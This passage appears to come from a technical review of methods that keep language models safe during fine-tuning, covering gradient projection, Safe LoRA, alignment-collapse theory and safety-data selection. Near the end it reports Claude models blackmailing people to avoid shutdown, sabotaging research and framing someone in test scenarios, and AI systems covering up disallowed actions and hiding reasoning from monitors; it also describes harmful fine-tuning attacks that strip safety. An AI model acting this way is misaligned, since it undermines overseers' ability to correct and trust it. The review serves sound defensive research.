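Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses, PCGrad either reaches the lowest value of their sum or converges to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point, each projection removes the whole gradient, so training stops. The proof assumes a learning rate of at most $1/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the summed losses.

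In the one-parameter model, the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between the two optima, 0 and 3. With the halved losses and a learning rate of 0.1, PCGrad starts at 0, where the safety gradient is zero, and moves to 0.3. It stops there permanently, before reaching the feasible values. With a learning rate of 0.5, which the theorem also allows, it would stop at 1.5, outside the safe set.

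*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) restates the guarantee as convergence to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change lowers both losses to first order. The best safe model is often such a point, but so are many unsafe models. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in small batches to keep the two gradients from pointing in exactly opposite directions, and their experiments did not stall.

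"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" also proves that a single PCGrad step can lower the summed loss more than an ordinary gradient step. This requires strong conflict, gradients of very different lengths, high curvature and a large enough learning rate. The required learning rate is at least $2/L$, twice the largest value the convergence theorem allows, so the two results never apply to the same run.

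### SafeGrad

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) projects only the task gradient, then adds the safety gradient with a weight $\rho$, as in the last row of the table. When the two gradients conflict, the projected task gradient has no first-order effect on the safety loss, so each step lowers that loss by about $\eta\rho\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$. While they conflict, the method can therefore settle only where the safety gradient is zero. In the one-parameter model, it would return the parameter to 0 and undo the task learning.

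Unlike an ordinary penalty weight, $\rho$ therefore affects how fast the safety loss falls more than it affects the final balance. This is consistent with the experiments, where raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4 to 3.4 at best, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%.

SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss, which penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's on the safety examples. This loss uses the probability of every possible next token, instead of just raising the probability of one written refusal. The two models are identical before the first step, so the loss and its gradient are zero, and the projection removes nothing until the current model starts to drift from the original.

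In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,000 SST-2 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The defences that needed safety data had 100 examples.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3% |
| safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 94.1% |
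| safety prompt added only after training | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7% |

SafeGrad was the only method that stayed effective as the share of harmful data grew. Its average harmful score was 2.9 on Llama-3-8B and 5.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, although it did much worse in Chen and colleagues' comparison for SPARD.

The projection's own contribution is less clear. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even in the last case, the gradient keeps about 99% of its length after projection. The choice of safety loss made a large difference. With ten safety examples and the same projection rule, the harmful score was 4.6 with the KL loss and 31.5 with the ordinary loss on written refusals. Their ablations don't include the KL loss without projection, a comparison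 that would separate the two effects.

The KL loss also takes a lot of compute, because the original model has to process every safety batch too. With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning. Replacing the KL loss with the ordinary safety loss cut SafeGrad's usage by about half but raised the harmful score from 4.4 to 11.7.

### Protecting capability during safety training

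The same idea works in the other direction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect general abilities while a model learns to be safer. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), computes gradients on small sets of general examples and removes from each safety gradient everything that lies in the subspace they span. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the update uses

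$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^\top g_{\text{safe}} .$$

OGPSA's update lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves the general losses unchanged to first order. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the part of the safety gradient shared with the general gradients even when that part would improve a general ability.

Sun and colleagues protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and estimated each from up to 200 examples. They trained on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and higher scores are better throughout.

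| Benchmark | Original | Standard training | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat (safety in real conversations) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The method preserved instruction-following almost completely and left the model about as safe as standard training did. Average gain rose from 33.98% to 42.74%, but this exaggerates the benefit. The average weights the relative change on each of ten benchmarks equally, and about 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the model answered roughly 3% of questions correctly instead of 0.5%.

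The protected directions have to be recent. In the DPO experiments, recomputing them every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35%, and never recomputing them gave 1.50%, about the same as no protection. But MMLU was two points higher with the original directions. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, OGPSA raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, less than the 4 hours 5 minutes needed when Sun and colleagues mixed in 10,000 general examples.

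### Projecting the finished change once

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) leaves training unchanged and modifies the resulting weight change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this method as SafeLoRA. For each layer, it computes the difference $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$ between a chat model and its base model. It compares the fine-tuning change $\Delta W$ with its projection onto the columns of $V$, and uses the projected version in the layers where the two differ most.

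The exact projection matrix is $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. If $V$ is square and invertible, this is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The exact formula did restore safety in one of Hsu and colleagues' tests, so missing rank or numerical error must have kept it from being the identity there. For speed, they normally use

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This matrix generally isn't a projection. It rescales the change by a different factor in each direction, and for an $n \times n$ layer the average factor is $\lVert V \rVert_F / n$. In a layer with $n = 4{,}096$, the average is below 0.01 unless $\lVert V \rVert_F$ exceeds 41. If the chat and base models are close, the operation mainly shrinks the fine-tuning change.

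This would explain the result of the strongest attack. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 95.8%. Applying Safe LoRA to every layer lowered it to 3.0%, the original rate, and nearly restored the model's MT-Bench score.

Projecting the update in fewer layers can preserve performance on a useful task. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 dialogues to summarise and 100 harmful examples, then used their method, Safe LoRA, to project the update in seven layers. Attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still above the 34% measured before fine-tuning. Mixing a few safety examples into the training data worked almost as well in this test and slightly better on Llama-3-8B. After training on Alpaca, however, 80% of attacks succeeded with the mixed-in safety examples, compared with 6.7% with Safe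 LoRA.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Safe LoRA assumes that the difference between the base and chat models identifies directions that matter specifically for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They projected later fine-tuning updates onto the main directions of that difference. Compared with projecting onto random directions that kept as much of the update, this made maths training more useful and harmful training more harmful. The model's behaviour seems to change easily along these directions, whatever it is learning.

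The researchers also tried to filter the harm out of a model trained on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Filtering reduced accuracy and harmfulness together. For Qwen-2.5 3B, a middle filter setting kept about a third of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning and about two-fifths of the increase in harmfulness. In another test, the main directions of the harmful changes overlapped more with those of the useful changes than with the reversed alignment change.

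Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained models on 4,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and no general data. In Qwen2.5-7B, training all the weights cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 40.1% to 0.1%, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fell from 71.2% to 60.4%. With LoRA, 7.8% of attacks still succeeded, but accuracy was 70.2%. They attribute this to LoRA placing the safety changes in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the model's existing weights.

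Subspaces of a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by only 1.6%, according to the formula that Ponkshe and colleagues use as a baseline. But Mou and colleagues report that safety training was more nearly perpendicular than training on code or finance, a difference that chance alone wouldn't explain.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different uses of a subspace. A trainer may be able to add refusals without much damage to other abilities, but still be unable to use the directions of past safety training to filter harm out of later updates. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that different refusals share most of their gradient directions doesn't settle whether such filtering works, since useful skills may share those directions too. These doubts apply most strongly to Safe LoRA.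 SafeGrad is less affected because it needs only the current safety gradient and can work even if no direction serves safety alone.

### Why protecting a direction is weaker

A perpendicular step leaves the safety loss unchanged only to first order, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose the safe set is the disc of radius 1, with safety loss $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Training starts on the edge, and the task pulls the parameters sideways for a total distance of 1. The table shows the final safety loss.

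| Rule | Ten steps of 0.1 | A hundred steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| remove the safety direction found at the start | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| recompute the direction at every step | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| project onto the disc after every step | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Each step of length $h$ perpendicular to the radius raises the squared radius by $h^2$. Recomputing the direction after each step makes the total error proportional to the step size, so small steps can keep it small. If the direction stays fixed, the parameters follow a straight line away from the curved edge, and smaller steps don't reduce the error.

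Removing conflicts also doesn't restore safety the model has already lost. If training starts with a safety loss of 0.6, perpendicular steps keep it at about 0.6 or let it rise. SafeGrad avoids this by adding the safety gradient, but without a threshold it has no test for whether the model is safe enough.

The removal is also imperfect in practice. A small safety batch gives only an estimate of the safety gradient. If that estimate is 45 degrees off, the projection can leave half the harmful component of a step that directly opposes safety. SafeGrad also passes the combined gradient to AdamW, which applies rescaling and momentum, so the task's contribution to the final step may no longer be perpendicular to the safety gradient.

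### Drift caused by curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update that is harmless at first can become harmful because the task gradient turns during training. They measure the rise in safety loss near the aligned model $\theta^*$ as approximately

$$\tfrac12 (\theta - \theta^*)^\top F\, (\theta - \theta^*),$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly small parameter changes alter the probabilities of the model's answers. With $g$ for the task gradient at $\theta^*$ and $H$ for its matrix of derivatives, their theory has three conditions.

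- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all the curvature in $F$ lies in a small subspace. Let $P$ be the projection onto it.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the task gradient has almost no component there, so $\lVert Pg \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling:** the task gradient turns towards the subspace as training proceeds, so $\lVert F^{1/2} P H g \rVert \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.

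For very small steps, training follows a smooth path, and after time $t$ the parameters have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3).$$

The first term barely enters the sensitive subspace, but the second adds drift of size at least $\gamma t^2/2$, weighted by $F^{1/2}$. The safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so it rises by about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the length of early training therefore multiplies this increase by 16.

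A model with two parameters shows how this happens. Let the safety loss be $y^2/2$ and the task loss near the start be $-x - xy$. At $(0,0)$, task training changes only $x$, which does not affect the safety loss. As $x$ grows, task training also increases $y$ at a rate of about $x$. After time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$, so the safety loss rises from 0.0000125 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.0002 at $t = 0.2$.

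### What Springer and colleagues measured

To test the first condition, the researchers estimated $F$ from gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. An estimate from 100 gradients has rank at most 100, so some concentration was inevitable.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table includes five of the datasets.

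| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
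| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score for each model, which measures the size of the weight change, weighted by $F$. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, though not the specially chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA introduces new directions that the original $F$ doesn't describe well.

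These experiments support the idea that some directions matter more for safety than others. They don't test the new part of the theory, because they measure neither $\gamma$ nor how safety loss grows over time. The results also don't show that damage is unavoidable, since Llama's harmfulness didn't rise after LoRA training on maths problems.

### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. A weaker assumption in an appendix still requires the safety gradient to be zero at the start. A real model that could become safer with a little more training doesn't satisfy either assumption, and its safety loss can change in proportion to $t$.

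The proof of the $t^4$ law also has a gap, because the quadratic formula for the safety loss can have an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The law holds in the two-parameter example because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic, but the proof doesn't establish it in general. Even the drift bound gives no information until $t$ exceeds roughly $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, when the curvature term becomes larger than the initial overlap.

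The theorem describes ordinary training without projection, but Springer and colleagues conclude that defences based on fixed projections only delay the damage. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which they cite as an example, identifies safety-relevant weight components before fine-tuning and freezes them. In the two-parameter example, however, a fixed projection that removes every change to $y$ would prevent the drift completely. Such a projection fails if the sensitive directions turn, as they do along the edge of the disc. Springer and colleagues expect them to turn, but they don't prove that this defeats a projected method. In their analysis, turning appears only as a correction that weakens the lower bound on drift.

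They also exempt projections that a trainer keeps updating. If we recompute the safety gradient at every step of the two-parameter example, $y$ rises to $\eta^2$ in the second step, while the safety gradient is still zero. After that, the projection removes every further update to $y$. With a learning rate of 0.01, $y$ stays at 0.0001 however long training continues. SafeGrad also recomputes its safety gradient at every step. With 25% harmful data, its harmful score stayed low throughout training, while the scores for Lisa and for mixing in safety examples kept rising. The ASCENT results suggest that recomputing the gradient every few steps might be enough.

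A correction that measures the safety loss avoids the argument more directly, because it responds to a rise in the loss whether the cause is a direct conflict, curvature or a change in the sensitive directions. With a threshold of 0.005 in the two-parameter example, $y$ would drift to 0.1 and repeated corrections would then hold it near that value. Curvature would affect how often the trainer has to correct the model, but it couldn't push the measured loss far past the threshold without triggering a correction. However, drift that makes the model answer other harmful requests would trigger no correction if the loss on the safety examples stayed low.

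## Does passing the training constraint mean the model is safe?

Every correction that measures a safety loss computes it on a set of safety examples, and the convergence theorems guarantee at most a low final loss on those examples. A model can satisfy this constraint and still answer harmful requests that the examples don't cover. More accurate projections don't solve this problem, because these unsafe models lie inside the set that the trainer projects onto.

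### Unsafe models inside the safe set

Suppose a model has two parameters. The first, $x$, controls how it answers requests about weapons, and the second, $y$, controls how it answers requests about fraud. The model refuses both at $(0,0)$, and the refusal loss is $x^2/2$ for weapons and $y^2/2$ for fraud. The task loss is $\big((x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big)/2$, which is lowest when both parameters are 1. The safety data contain only requests about weapons, and the constraint allows a refusal loss of at most 0.005 on them, so the safe set is the strip where $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

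Projected gradient descent converges to $(0.1, 1)$. The sets are convex, the corrections are exact and the measured safety loss is 0.005, as required. But the loss on refusing fraud is 0.5, the same as it would be without any corrections.

The result improves if the two kinds of request share parameters. Let the answers about fraud depend on $x\cos\varphi + y\sin\varphi$, where a small angle $\varphi$ means the two kinds of request rely on nearly the same direction. At 30 degrees, corrections on weapons alone cut the fraud loss from 0.93 to 0.17. At 10 degrees, they cut it from 0.67 to 0.04. This could explain why a refusal of one general question restored many other refusals in the one-shot experiments by Zhang and colleagues, while a refusal about malware restored fewer. A trainer can't see this angle in the training loss, so only tests on other kinds of request show how far the protection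 extends.

### A bound on the hidden gap

Such gaps are likely when a trainer has to use a substitute for the developer's unpublished alignment data. In their study of trade-offs, Chen and colleagues bound the damage a poor substitute can do to safety. (Their Theorem 2, on overlapping prompts, concerns the loss of capability.) Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts in the original alignment data and $\mu$ the distribution of answers to each prompt, and let $\hat D$ and $\hat\mu$ be the corresponding distributions for the substitute. The safety gap $G_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ is the model's loss on the original data minus the lowest possible loss on that data.

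Theorem 1 covers a model that minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the substitute. With the constants from the proof, it becomes

$$G_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{2C}{\lambda} + 4C\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat D, D) + 4C\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x), \mu(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

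Here $C$ is the largest absolute value that an answer's log-probability can have. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions assign. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The proof splits the gap into three differences:

1. The model's loss on the original data can exceed its loss on the substitute only as far as the two datasets differ. This contributes half of each TV term.
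2. The model's loss on the substitute can exceed the lowest possible value by at most $2C/\lambda$. Otherwise, a model that matched the substitute perfectly would have a lower combined loss, whatever its task loss.
3. The lowest possible losses on the two datasets can also differ. This contributes the other half of the TV terms and the KL term.

Raising the penalty weight shrinks only the first term of the bound. The other terms depend entirely on the data, so optimisation cannot remove them.

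Theorem 1 assumes an exact minimum of the penalised problem, which alternating training may never reach. But the first step of the proof holds for any model. If a model's loss on the substitute is at most $\tau$, its loss on the original data is at most

$$\tau + 2C\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat D, D) + 2C\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x), \mu(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This version applies to any method that reaches the safe set, including projection, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose the original data cover five kinds of harm equally, and the substitute covers only four, with the same prompts and answers for those four. The distance between the prompt distributions is 0.2, so the bound is $\tau + 0.4C$. In the worst case, the missing kind can add $0.2C$. For a refusal of 50 tokens, each with a probability of at least 1%, $C$ is about 230 and $0.2C$ is 46. A limit of 0.2 per token,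 like SPARD's, would allow a total loss of only 10 for the same refusal.

These are upper limits, and a mismatch may do no harm if the model treats both kinds of request alike. Chen and colleagues' earlier comparison of two substitutes fits the theorem, and using the original data worked best. However, these experiments didn't measure harmful behaviour.

### Asking the model to write its own safety data

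In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) try to reduce the mismatch by generating the substitute from the aligned model. They prompt the model to write requests on safety topics and then answer them. Filters remove duplicates, irrelevant requests and text to which the model assigns unusually high or low probability. A separate safety classifier identifies unsafe answers, which the method replaces with safer ones. Fang and colleagues mix the generated examples into the fine-tuning data, where they make up 10% of the total. They don't alternate between capability updates and safety corrections, but a correction step could use the same examples.

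They fine-tuned four models on five ordinary tasks and measured the percentage of harmful responses on four sets of safety prompts. Aegis, like BeaverTails, is a public safety dataset. The table averages the results over the tasks.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama3 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
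| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

Using BeaverTails as safety data made three of the four models much more harmful than using none. Fang and colleagues blame noisy examples that nobody had checked thoroughly. A projection method that used those examples would repeatedly pull the model towards the same bad answers, so enforcing the constraint better could make the model less safe.

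The generated data worked well on all four models, usually with little loss of accuracy, although Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, fell from 82.35% to 73.09%. Of the four models, only OLMo2 has published alignment data. Using that data gave OLMo2 a harmful score of 0.60, close to the 0.50 it got with the generated data. But OLMo2 scored only 0.95 without any safety data, so the two datasets could differ only slightly in how much they lowered the score.

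Fang and colleagues explain the success by saying that the generated data closely match the original. They write the mismatch as a sum of two terms, one for the prompts and one for the answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{generated}) = \mathrm{KL}(D\,\Vert\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The paper argues that both terms are small, but the evidence for this is limited. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated prompts scored 0.455 against OLMo2's original prompts, and the generated answers scored 0.646 against the original answers. Public datasets averaged 0.293 for prompts and 0.244 for answers, so the generated data are closer to the original data but far from identical. The first term is infinite if the model never generates some kind of prompt found in the original data, however similar the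 rest are.

For Llama3, most of the benefit came from correcting the aligned model's mistakes. The unedited generated data gave a harmful score of 5.91, hardly better than no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the score to 4.99, and rewriting them instead lowered it to 0.58. These corrections make the data differ from what the model would have written, so similarity can't be the main explanation.

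The amount of safety data also had an effect that the theorem doesn't predict. Raising its share from 10% to 30% raises $\lambda$ from 0.11 to 0.43 and cuts the first term of the bound by about three quarters. But with the same increase, Llama3's harmful score after training on GSM8K rose from 0.86 to 8.07 on WildJailbreak, the set of disguised harmful requests. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples introduced noise.

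### Choosing relevant and varied examples

If safety data are plentiful, a trainer can choose the most useful ones. Chen and colleagues tested this for SPARD. They mixed GSM8K with harmful examples from BeaverTails and scored each safe example by its highest similarity to any example in that mixture:

$$q_i = \max_{z \,\in\, \text{fine-tuning data}} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, z).$$

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the two texts. As the average similarity of the chosen examples rose, attack success fell from 68.8% to 11.4%, then increased to 16.6% at an average similarity of about 0.94. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to redundancy, since the closest examples covered only a narrow range of harms.

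Their solution is a determinantal point process, a way of sampling sets that favours variety. The probability of choosing a set $S$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\prod_{i \in S} q_i^{2\beta}\Big) \det(K_S),$$

where $K_S$ lists the similarities between the chosen examples and $\beta$, set to 4, controls how much relevance counts. For two examples with similarity $s$ to each other, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which approaches zero as they become interchangeable. A pair with relevance 0.95 each and mutual similarity 0.98 gets a weight of 0.017. A slightly less relevant but more varied pair, with values of 0.90 and 0.80, gets 0.067 and is almost four times as likely. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the method adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the weight most.

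Choosing only the most similar examples gave Qwen an average attack success rate of 16.51%, no better than random choice (15.85%) and well above SPARD's 9.45%. Selection takes under four minutes, most of it spent computing the representations. As in GR-SAP, adding more safe examples eventually stopped helping: SPARD was safest when they equalled about 3% to 5% of the task data, and slightly less safe beyond that.

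These results don't show that safety examples should resemble the task. The mixture included the attacker's harmful examples, so a safety example could score highly by resembling the attack rather than a maths problem. The test requests came from the same collections as the attack, so safety examples that resembled the attack may have helped because they also resembled the test. A trainer who expects one kind of attack and faces another might see a much smaller gain.

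### Overfitting to the safety data

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied what happens when the safety data are deliberately narrow. One experiment examined emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and treated that advice as the task, so the ideal model would give bad answers about medicine and good ones about everything else. Their safety data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

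Simply adding these examples to the training data made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved its general behaviour, but the model then learned less of the task. Azarbal and colleagues call this overfitting to the proxy, because the model learns the particular safety examples rather than the broader behaviour they represent. A larger and more varied safety dataset worked better.

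They compared seven methods:

- mixing in the safety examples, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on those examples close to the original model's
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations of the examples
- removing the part of each task gradient that lies along the safety gradient
- Safe LoRA
- DPO on pairs of good and bad answers
- O-LoRA, which trains safety and the task in nearly perpendicular adapters

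For most methods, varying the strength of the protection traces a curve, with general alignment on one axis and task performance on the other. A better method has a curve further out on both axes. In the medical experiment, the KL penalty and DPO had the best curves, and Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods shown. On every curve, task performance fell as alignment rose.

Another experiment trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the assistant agreed with it. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm users' wrong answers, even about capital cities. The safety data consisted of corrections of false claims about capitals. Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths skill and honesty, but the results varied widely across six runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

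A simpler experiment shows that a narrow constraint can protect very little. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word, using words from seven categories. The model got every answer right. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy in all the other categories fell to zero.

Adding training examples for one word from another category restored the right answers for that word, but mostly not for other words in the same category. With five words, accuracy rose within the category and often in others too. Random strings were the easiest to recover, and adding one restored much of the accuracy on the rest. Words about negative emotions were the hardest to recover and the closest in meaning to the words that had changed. Adding them rarely helped other categories. A model could therefore satisfy the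 constraint on the added word while still giving wrong answers for almost all the other words the constraint was meant to cover.

### Interleaving better examples

*Selective Generalization* favours a KL penalty over mixing in safety data, but *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several defences and finds that interleaving carefully selected safety data works best. A KL penalty and a method that steers the model's internal activity along an "evil" direction during training each reduced general misalignment by about 95%. But unlike the selected data, the KL penalty made it much harder to learn tasks that required the model to depart far from its original behaviour.

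The results are compatible because they come from safety data of different quality. Azarbal and colleagues added a small, fixed set of examples, while the interleaving method used deliberately selected ones. The KL penalty also gets more information from each example, which fits SafeGrad's results with only ten safety examples. Trainers may therefore do better with a KL penalty when they have little safety data and with selected examples when they have a large pool to choose from.

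Different kinds of examples worked best in the two studies, but in both cases they resembled the situations in the test. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found that general examples prevented emergent misalignment better than examples from the same domain as the harmful data. In the maths experiment, only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors. SPARD's selection results can plausibly be read the same way. This pattern suggests choosing safety data to match the situations where the model must stay safe, whether or not those situations resemble the task.

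### Training on cases like the test

A developer can rarely list all of those situations. Anthropic faced this problem after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. The models acted as agents that could send emails, and blackmail offered a way to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix this. These attempts used ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead of alternation, but the results show how far safety data can generalise in a capable model.

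Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 scenarios resembling the tests, in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%.

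This was a success by the standard of a training constraint, but training on similar cases didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

A very different dataset worked better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model never has to choose an action. The model did as well on the original tests after training on 3 million tokens of this data as it did with 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the tests, and it had the best overall score in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. The final step in producing the data rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

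Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also carried over to the tests. It lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the test and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on scenarios like the test. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

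Some failures have happened outside fictional scenarios. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. It also warns that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A separate behavioural test would then also be less informative.

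### Separate tests can disagree

A model can pass one safety test and fail another, even if it was trained on neither. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and compared it with the original model on several sets of harmful requests. The fine-tuned model was safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. Results also depended on the judge used to measure safety. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, its answers became less harmful by one judge's ratings, but it complied with more of the harmful requests by another's.

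But optimising for tests doesn't always produce narrow results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving general capability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by fitting the details of any one, much as varied safety examples helped SPARD. Anthropic cautions in its summary that the audits are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other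 tasks.
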